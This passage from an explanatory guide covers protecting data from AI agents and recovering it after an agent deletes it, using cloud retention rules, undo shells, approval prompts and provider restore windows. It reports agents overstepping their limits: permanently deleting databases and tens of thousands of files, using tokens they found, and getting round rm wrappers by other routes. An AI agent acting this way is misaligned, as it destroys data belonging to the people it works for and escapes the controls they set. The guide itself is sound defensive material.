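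The table shows who can remove each protection. If the agent's credentials belong to anyone in the middle column, that protection depends on the agent not removing it.

| Protection | Who can switch it off | What an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody until the lock ends, except by closing the account | Hide the file behind a delete marker |
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission | The same |
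| AWS Backup vault lock, compliance mode | Nobody after the grace period, except by closing the account | Disable a machine image |
| AWS Backup vault lock, governance mode | Anyone with enough permissions | The same |
| gmail.modify scope | The mailbox's owner, by granting a broader scope | Trash everything, send mail |
| Content manager role in a shared drive | A Manager or a Workspace administrator | Trash or overwrite files |
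| Denied deletion of S3 versions | Anyone who can edit the policy | Hide files; purge them if it can edit lifecycle rules |
| Key Vault soft delete | Nobody, but anyone with the purge permission can bypass it | Stop programs that need the key |
| Key Vault purge protection | Nobody | The same |
| RDS deletion protection | Anyone who can modify the database | Delete tables |

### Trash commands instead of rm

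When an agent deletes files on a computer's own disk, no service keeps them for a time first, so any delay before permanent deletion has to come from the command. On Linux, the free package trash-cli provides `trash-put`, which moves a file to the desktop's trash. The user can tell the agent to use it, or can add a small program named `rm` that calls `trash-put` and put it where the system will find it before the real `rm`.

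A shell alias, which replaces one typed command with another, is less reliable than a replacement program because shells often load aliases only when a person is typing, and agents usually run commands another way. A replacement program catches only commands that call `rm` by its short name. The agent can still call the original by its full path, use the `-delete` option of `find`, or write a script that removes files directly. The agent that deleted 48,218 files through Windows junctions used its own script, so a substitute for `rm` would not have helped. If that script had moved the old test copy to the recycle bin as a single folder on the same disk, the linked live files would have stayed in place.

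Moving files to the trash doesn't free space. Software builds create and delete thousands of temporary files, which fill the trash, and an agent told to free space can empty it with one more command. A local trash therefore does not meet the second recovery condition. It is still useful in the ordinary case where the agent deletes the wrong folder and nothing else happens.

### Saving the earlier state

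Another approach is to save a copy just before each change. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that turns a plain-language request into code and runs it so that the user can undo the changes. Software such as Docker already isolates changes with an overlay, a layer that collects new versions of files and leaves the originals unchanged. Other programs can't read the changes until the user accepts them, and the user can't undo them after that.

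NaSh does the opposite, using an inverse overlay. When a command runs, it changes the real files immediately, and NaSh saves the old versions in a separate layer for that command. To undo the command, NaSh copies the old versions back. The user can undo one command and keep the later ones, or restore only some of the files it changed. Each file also has a version number, so the shell can warn the user if something else has changed the file since.

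Keeping old layers uses disk space. Gyawali and colleagues compare discarding one to emptying a recycle bin, and suggest that the shell could discard the oldest layers automatically when space runs low. An agent that wrote enough data could then cause the shell to discard copies that somebody still needed, even if the agent deleted nothing itself.

Saved files don't help with a deletion in somebody else's service. NaSh blocks network access unless the user allows it, and its designers have two proposals for making API calls undoable:

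- An **undo stub** is a matching "undo" routine that the provider writes for an API call. It might work only for a limited time, or reverse the action but not the payment.
- An **undo context** is information that comes back with the response to a call. It includes what the program needs to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline.

Suppose the practice's client software has a call that deletes a client's record, along with documents in a service that keeps deleted files for 30 days and images in one that keeps them for seven. Each service returns its own undo context, and the client software combines them and reports the earlier deadline, seven days, to the agent. That would be much better than the empty success messages that OneDrive returns. AWS Secrets Manager already includes such a deadline in its response.

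*NaSh* is a design paper and reports no tests. Providers also have to write and maintain undo stubs, and an agent's owner can't do that for Google or Microsoft. The owner can instead have the agent's wrapper save a copy before each call, somewhere the agent can't delete it, and cancel the call if the copy fails. Waghmare and Sufi's file tests worked this way. Copying a large database could take many minutes, so it makes sense only before major changes.

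### How far an agent can backtrack

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what an agent can still undo when its user changes the request halfway through. They sort actions into four classes, much like the five that Waghmare and Sufi use:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Setting a flag, then clearing it |
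| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Cancelling a booking for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

"Idempotent" means something different here than in the MCP hints, where it can describe a permanent deletion. Zhai and colleagues also list creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair. Deleting a file undoes its creation, but a deleted file can be recreated only if somebody kept its contents. The class of a deletion therefore depends on both the call and the backups.

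From these classes, Zhai and colleagues calculate a reversibility ratio, the share of the agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has four tools, one each for reading files, trashing and restoring them, sending email and deleting permanently, the first two count and the ratio is 0.5. Removing permanent deletion raises it to two out of three. They argue that the tools have to change because no improvement in the model can undo the harm from an irreversible action once the agent has taken it.

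They tested a method that finds the earliest action in conflict with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point, and continues from there. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, across seven ways of handling a change of plan. A separate instance of DeepSeek's model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| What the agent did with the new request | Average score | Completed actions discarded |
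|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict scored about as well as starting over and discarded far less work. The result was weaker with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, where going back scored 2.07 and ignoring the new request scored 2.08. The paper still describes the method on that model as better than ignoring the request.

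These experiments used simulated tools, with their classes labelled in advance, to plan an event, arrange travel and publish a report. They therefore can't show whether an agent could recover deleted data through a real API. The advice to postpone irreversible steps is still easy to apply to deletions. For example, the agent can move files to the trash all week, and a person can review and purge them on Friday.

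### Approval for deletions

Many agents can ask the user for approval before they call specific tools. A sensible setting is to allow `trash_file` without a prompt and require approval for `permanently_delete_file`, since people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully. Approval takes the user's attention and prevents the agent from working unattended. It also fails often. In Yan's study, people approved most of the actions they had not asked for. Approval also can't help when a command looks right but deletes the wrong folder.

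Gyawali and colleagues add that users may not understand a raw API request, and suggest showing the relevant documentation beside it. For a deletion, the prompt should also show where the item will go and who can restore it.

Requiring approval is a much stronger safeguard when the agent can't act without it. If only the practice manager's account can purge, the agent can prepare a list of items, but the manager has to sign in and delete them. Even if the agent skips the approval request, its own token can't purge anything.

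Some companies sell software that promises to prevent or roll back an agent's mistakes. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of the database tool company Prisma, that such losses are "tool failures" and not agent failures. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club partly support this, but Prisma has a commercial interest in the argument. A rollback product can restore only what it recorded, and only where it still has access. Buyers should treat its promises as unproven until they have deleted something disposable through the API the agent uses and recovered it with the product.

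### Three protections for the appointment book

The practice's Drive setup failed its trial because the agent could purge the trash and the nightly backup was too old. Suppose the practice now pays for Google Workspace, moves its appointment book to a shared drive and adds three protections:

1. The agent has its own account, with the Content manager role. The practice manager is the only Manager.
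2. A program copies the book every hour from 09:00 to 18:00 to an S3 bucket in a separate AWS account. It has only Viewer access to the drive, and it can add objects to the bucket but not delete them. The bucket locks each copy in compliance mode for 14 days, and a lifecycle rule removes it afterwards.
3. Every evening, a script emails the receptionist a list of the files that anyone trashed that day, and who trashed them. Google records both for shared drives.

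The practice still takes about four bookings an hour between 08:00 and 18:00. If something goes wrong at 15:40, the newest copy is from 15:00:

| What happens at 15:40 | What the practice does | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trashes the book | The receptionist restores it from the trash | None |
| The agent tries to delete the book permanently | Nothing, because Google rejects the request | None |
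| The agent overwrites the book with the wrong data | The manager restores an earlier version in Drive, or the 15:00 copy | About three at most |
| The agent finds the manager's token and deletes the book permanently | The manager restores the 15:00 copy | About three |

The evening list is for files that nobody opens every day. If the agent trashes a folder of old insurance forms, the receptionist probably wouldn't notice it was gone within the 30 days that Google keeps it in the trash, but can see it on the list that evening.

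Hourly copies of the appointment book need little storage. Over 14 days, at most 140 copies of 5 MB each take up 700 MB. The same schedule for 200 GB of X-rays would need 28 TB, so the practice should copy only new and changed X-ray files and use variable retention to keep the old ones locked.

If a client asks the practice to erase their data, the receptionist removes their entry from the live book. The last locked copy that includes it expires a little over two weeks later, well within the usual one-month deadline.

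The practice manager can still get around these safeguards by promoting the agent to Manager and closing the AWS account. An agent that found both of the manager's logins could do the same, so neither login should be stored on a computer where the agent runs.

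## Getting data back after an agent has deleted it

Even with a careful setup, an agent will sometimes delete something important. How much data people can recover depends on what they do in the first few hours, because some copies expire quickly and a hasty attempt to restore the data can destroy others.

### The steps in order

1. Stop the agent and revoke its token. It may be partway through a longer deletion, or may try to repair its mistake and destroy a surviving copy. Closing its window can leave commands running in the background, and revoking the token cuts off any that call the service. If the agent may have found a different token, as it did at PocketOS, revoke every token it could have read. Don't close the account or delete the project, because that can delete the backups too.
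2. Pause file syncing and stop writing to the affected disk. A laptop that has been switched off since before the deletion still has the files, and will delete them when it reconnects, so start it somewhere without a network and copy them off. Stopping keeps new data from overwriting the deleted files, unless TRIM has already cleared them. Also pause any backup program that keeps a fixed number of copies, since each new copy of an emptied folder pushes out an older, good one.
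3. Save the agent's log on another device, including the exact call, the item's ID, the time and the response. The call determines where the item went, and the time determines how long it will stay there. The agent's own statement about whether the data is recoverable should be checked against the service.
4. List every layer that may hold a copy, such as the trash, saved versions and backups. For each one, note when it expires, how recent its data is and who can reach it.
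5. Ask an administrator or the provider for help straight away, while other people check the trash and the backups. Support can take days to answer, and retention periods keep running in the meantime. If the service offers a hold that prevents purging, ask for that first.
6. Restore to a separate place, so that a bad restoration can't overwrite newer work. If the service restores only to the original location, copy whatever is there now somewhere else beforehand.
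7. Compare the number of items and their dates with a record from before the deletion. A restoration can finish without an error and still be incomplete or months out of date.
8. Merge in the work people have done since the deletion. Keep the untouched backup until they have used the merged version for a while.

SharePoint shows why the log should include the exact call. An ordinary delete through Microsoft Graph sends a file to the recycle bin. But SharePoint's own APIs have separate calls for recycling and deleting an item, and according to Microsoft, the delete call purges the item immediately, skipping both the site's recycle bin and the second one behind it. If the log shows only that the agent "deleted" a file, nobody can tell whether to look in the bin or call Microsoft.

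For files on a computer, a Cursor employee suggested a similar order in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on the company's forum. A user had asked the agent to download a copy of a code project and lost nearly everything in the Desktop and Documents folders. After the usual advice to stop writing to the disk and try a recovery program, the employee suggested checking OneDrive's recycle bin and earlier versions, Windows File History and any external backups. On a solid-state drive, it makes more sense to check OneDrive before trying a recovery program, because that is more likely to work and OneDrive's copies expire.

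The employee also mentioned Git's reflog, a local record of the saved versions a project has recently pointed to. It can help a developer find versions that no longer appear in the project's history, provided that the `.git` folder survived. None of this helped the user much, who had no backups and didn't use GitHub.

### Why the deadline comes first

It is best to find out when each copy of the deleted data expires before deciding which one to use, because a good copy may be gone by tomorrow. Comparing and merging the copies can wait a week without much harm.

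Suppose the veterinary practice keeps its client records in an Amazon RDS database, with a retention period of three days for automated backups. At 17:00 on Friday 4 December 2026, an agent deletes the database with a call that keeps the automated backups but skips the final snapshot. The receptionist discovers the loss at 09:00 on Saturday. The practice has three possible sources:

| Copy | How recent its data is | Last chance to restore it | Who can restore it |
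|---|---|---|---|
| Automated backups | Within about five minutes of the deletion | Monday 7 December, 17:00 at the latest | The IT contractor |
| Anything AWS Support can find | Unknown | Thursday 10 December, 17:00, if at all | AWS |
| Manual snapshot | 1 September | None, until somebody deletes it | The IT contractor |

The automated backups are the best copy, but they expire first. The September snapshot lasts longest, but it lacks three months of records. Someone in a hurry might restore it, see a screen full of clients and stop worrying. If the contractor didn't start looking for the missing autumn records until Tuesday, the automated backups would be gone, and AWS might still find something for only about two more days.

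On Saturday morning, 56 hours remain before the Monday deadline. The contractor uses the automated backups to create a new database with the data as it stood at 16:55 on Friday, then immediately makes a manual snapshot of it. That snapshot has no expiry date, so the rest of the work can wait until after Monday.

Next, the contractor checks the new database. It has 11,936 clients, compared with 11,930 in the practice's report of 30 November and only 11,800 in the September snapshot. The count and the newest entry, from 16:52 on Friday, suggest that it is complete. But the agent may have changed some records before deleting the database, which the count wouldn't show. If the log shows that the agent began editing records at 16:30, the contractor should also restore a copy from 16:29 and compare the two.

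Merging the databases can also damage client records. On Saturday, the receptionist kept working in a database restored from the September snapshot and added three new clients, which the software numbered 11,801 to 11,803. In the newer database, those numbers belong to people who joined in September. If the contractor copies the three records across by number, they could overwrite existing clients' records, or one dog's vaccinations could end up in another dog's file. The receptionist should instead re-enter the three clients under new numbers.

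A copy can also expire earlier than people expect. In SharePoint, a deleted file has 93 days across both recycle bins, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*. If somebody empties the first bin on day 90, the file moves to the second with three days left. When the second bin exceeds its size limit, SharePoint purges the oldest items, so an agent that deletes a large library could make it purge files that other people still hope to recover.

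### What providers offer after a hard delete

Some providers publish a procedure for restoring data that the user can no longer reach, while others only invite customers to contact support. A published procedure is much safer to rely on, although none of those below guarantees that a particular item will be restored.

| Service | Who can restore the data | For how long | What the provider has published |
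|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, on Workspace | The organisation's administrator | 25 days after the user empties the trash | A procedure |
| Gmail, on Workspace | The organisation's administrator | 25 days after permanent deletion | A procedure |
| SharePoint | Microsoft's support staff, at an administrator's request | 14 days after permanent deletion | A procedure, for whole sites |
| Amazon RDS | AWS Support | Up to six days after the request to delete | A possibility |
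| Dropbox | Perhaps Dropbox's support staff | No stated period | An invitation to ask |

Google's procedure for Drive restores everything removed within a range of dates and can't restore one file on its own. According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, the range has to include the day the user emptied the trash, which may be weeks after the agent put the file there. A narrow range brings back fewer files that people meant to delete, which is another reason to save the log. Everything returns to its original location, but the owner has to share it with colleagues again.

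Restoration can take several days, and it stops if the account runs out of storage. If an administrator starts a second restoration before the first finishes, one of the two will stop. Google describes restoring files that a user removed by emptying the trash, but doesn't mention files that a program deleted with files.delete. An organisation that intends to rely on this procedure should test whether it restores files deleted with that call.

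Gmail works much the same way. A message that first spends 30 days in the trash stays recoverable for a total of 55 days. If a message skipped the trash, it is safest to count on only 25 days from the deletion. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* warns that nobody can pause a restoration once it starts. If the organisation has Vault, Google's archiving tool, Google recommends first placing the mailbox on hold there so that nothing expires during the wait. Administrators can't recover deleted labels this way. Google says it can't restore the messages after the 25 days either.

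Google tells people with personal accounts to check the trash and the bin on their own device. It says that Drive's support staff can't recover photos, which have a separate 60-day bin in Google Photos. Support staff may still restore other files on request, but they aren't obliged to.

Microsoft keeps backups of SharePoint for 14 days after a permanent deletion, and its support staff can restore a whole site to an earlier point but not a single file. To recover a price list, the practice would have to roll back the site that contained it. That would presumably undo everyone's later changes, so somebody should copy those out first. Microsoft warns that nobody can restore a file after permanentDelete, which is probably true of the file by itself, but the site's backup might still contain it. Microsoft says it no longer has the data after the 14 days.

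AWS says only that it may be able to recover a deleted RDS database. It recovered Grigorev's, but recovery is less likely for a customer who calls on the fifth day or who had turned off automated backups.

Dropbox says that nobody can recover a file after someone chooses "Delete permanently", yet it tells people who did so by mistake to contact support. For ordinary deletions, in April 2024 it listed recovery periods of 30 days on its basic and family plans, 180 days on plans such as Professional and Standard, and 365 days on its larger business plans. It said it could not recover files after that.

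Dropbox staff may look for the files anyway. In *Files accidentally deleted more than 30 days ago. Can I restore them?*, Nick76 asked about important files deleted about 50 days earlier. A reply, apparently from a Dropbox employee, said the company couldn't do much, but offered to email the user as a last resort to make sure. Such a check is worth requesting, but nobody should count on one when deciding what an agent may delete.

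Davidov recovered his photos from iCloud within the ordinary 30 days, so his case doesn't show what Apple can do after a hard delete. Railway did recover the PocketOS database after a hard delete, but it hasn't done the same for every customer, so that recovery too is better regarded as goodwill.

### The television season with no working backup

In October 2026, a Swedish television company lost the finished edit of a season, and its backup failed. There is only weak evidence that an AI agent caused the loss, although the case spread as another story about a destructive agent.

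The programme was *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edited season. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, adds that these sources saw no hope of recovering the files. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, says many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 at first confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an agent.

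TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told Aftonbladet that this was human error, not an AI agent acting independently. Landymore noted that her words left open the possibility that an agent had acted on someone's instructions. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) later reported that TV4 had investigated and found that a person's mistake caused the deletion, with no AI involved.

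TV4 has an interest in protecting its image, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* speculates that the agent's job included managing files, but acknowledges that nobody had reported what its job was. Unless new evidence appears, the case should not count as a deletion by an agent.

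The failure of the backup is better established. Lindqvist called it the big problem and said the production company still had the raw footage but would have to edit the whole season again. TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The company evidently expected its backup to cover the edit, but no published account appears to explain what kind of backup it was, where it was kept or why it failed. It may have stopped running, covered only the footage, or produced copies that nobody could open.

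The footage made it possible to rebuild the season, but not to recover the editors' work. An edit is largely a set of instructions about which pieces of footage to use and in what order, stored in a project file that is usually tiny compared with the footage. If Mastiff's editors worked in the usual way, a daily copy of that file in a separate account would have cost very little and saved most of their decisions. Occasionally opening a copy on another computer would have shown whether the backup worked.
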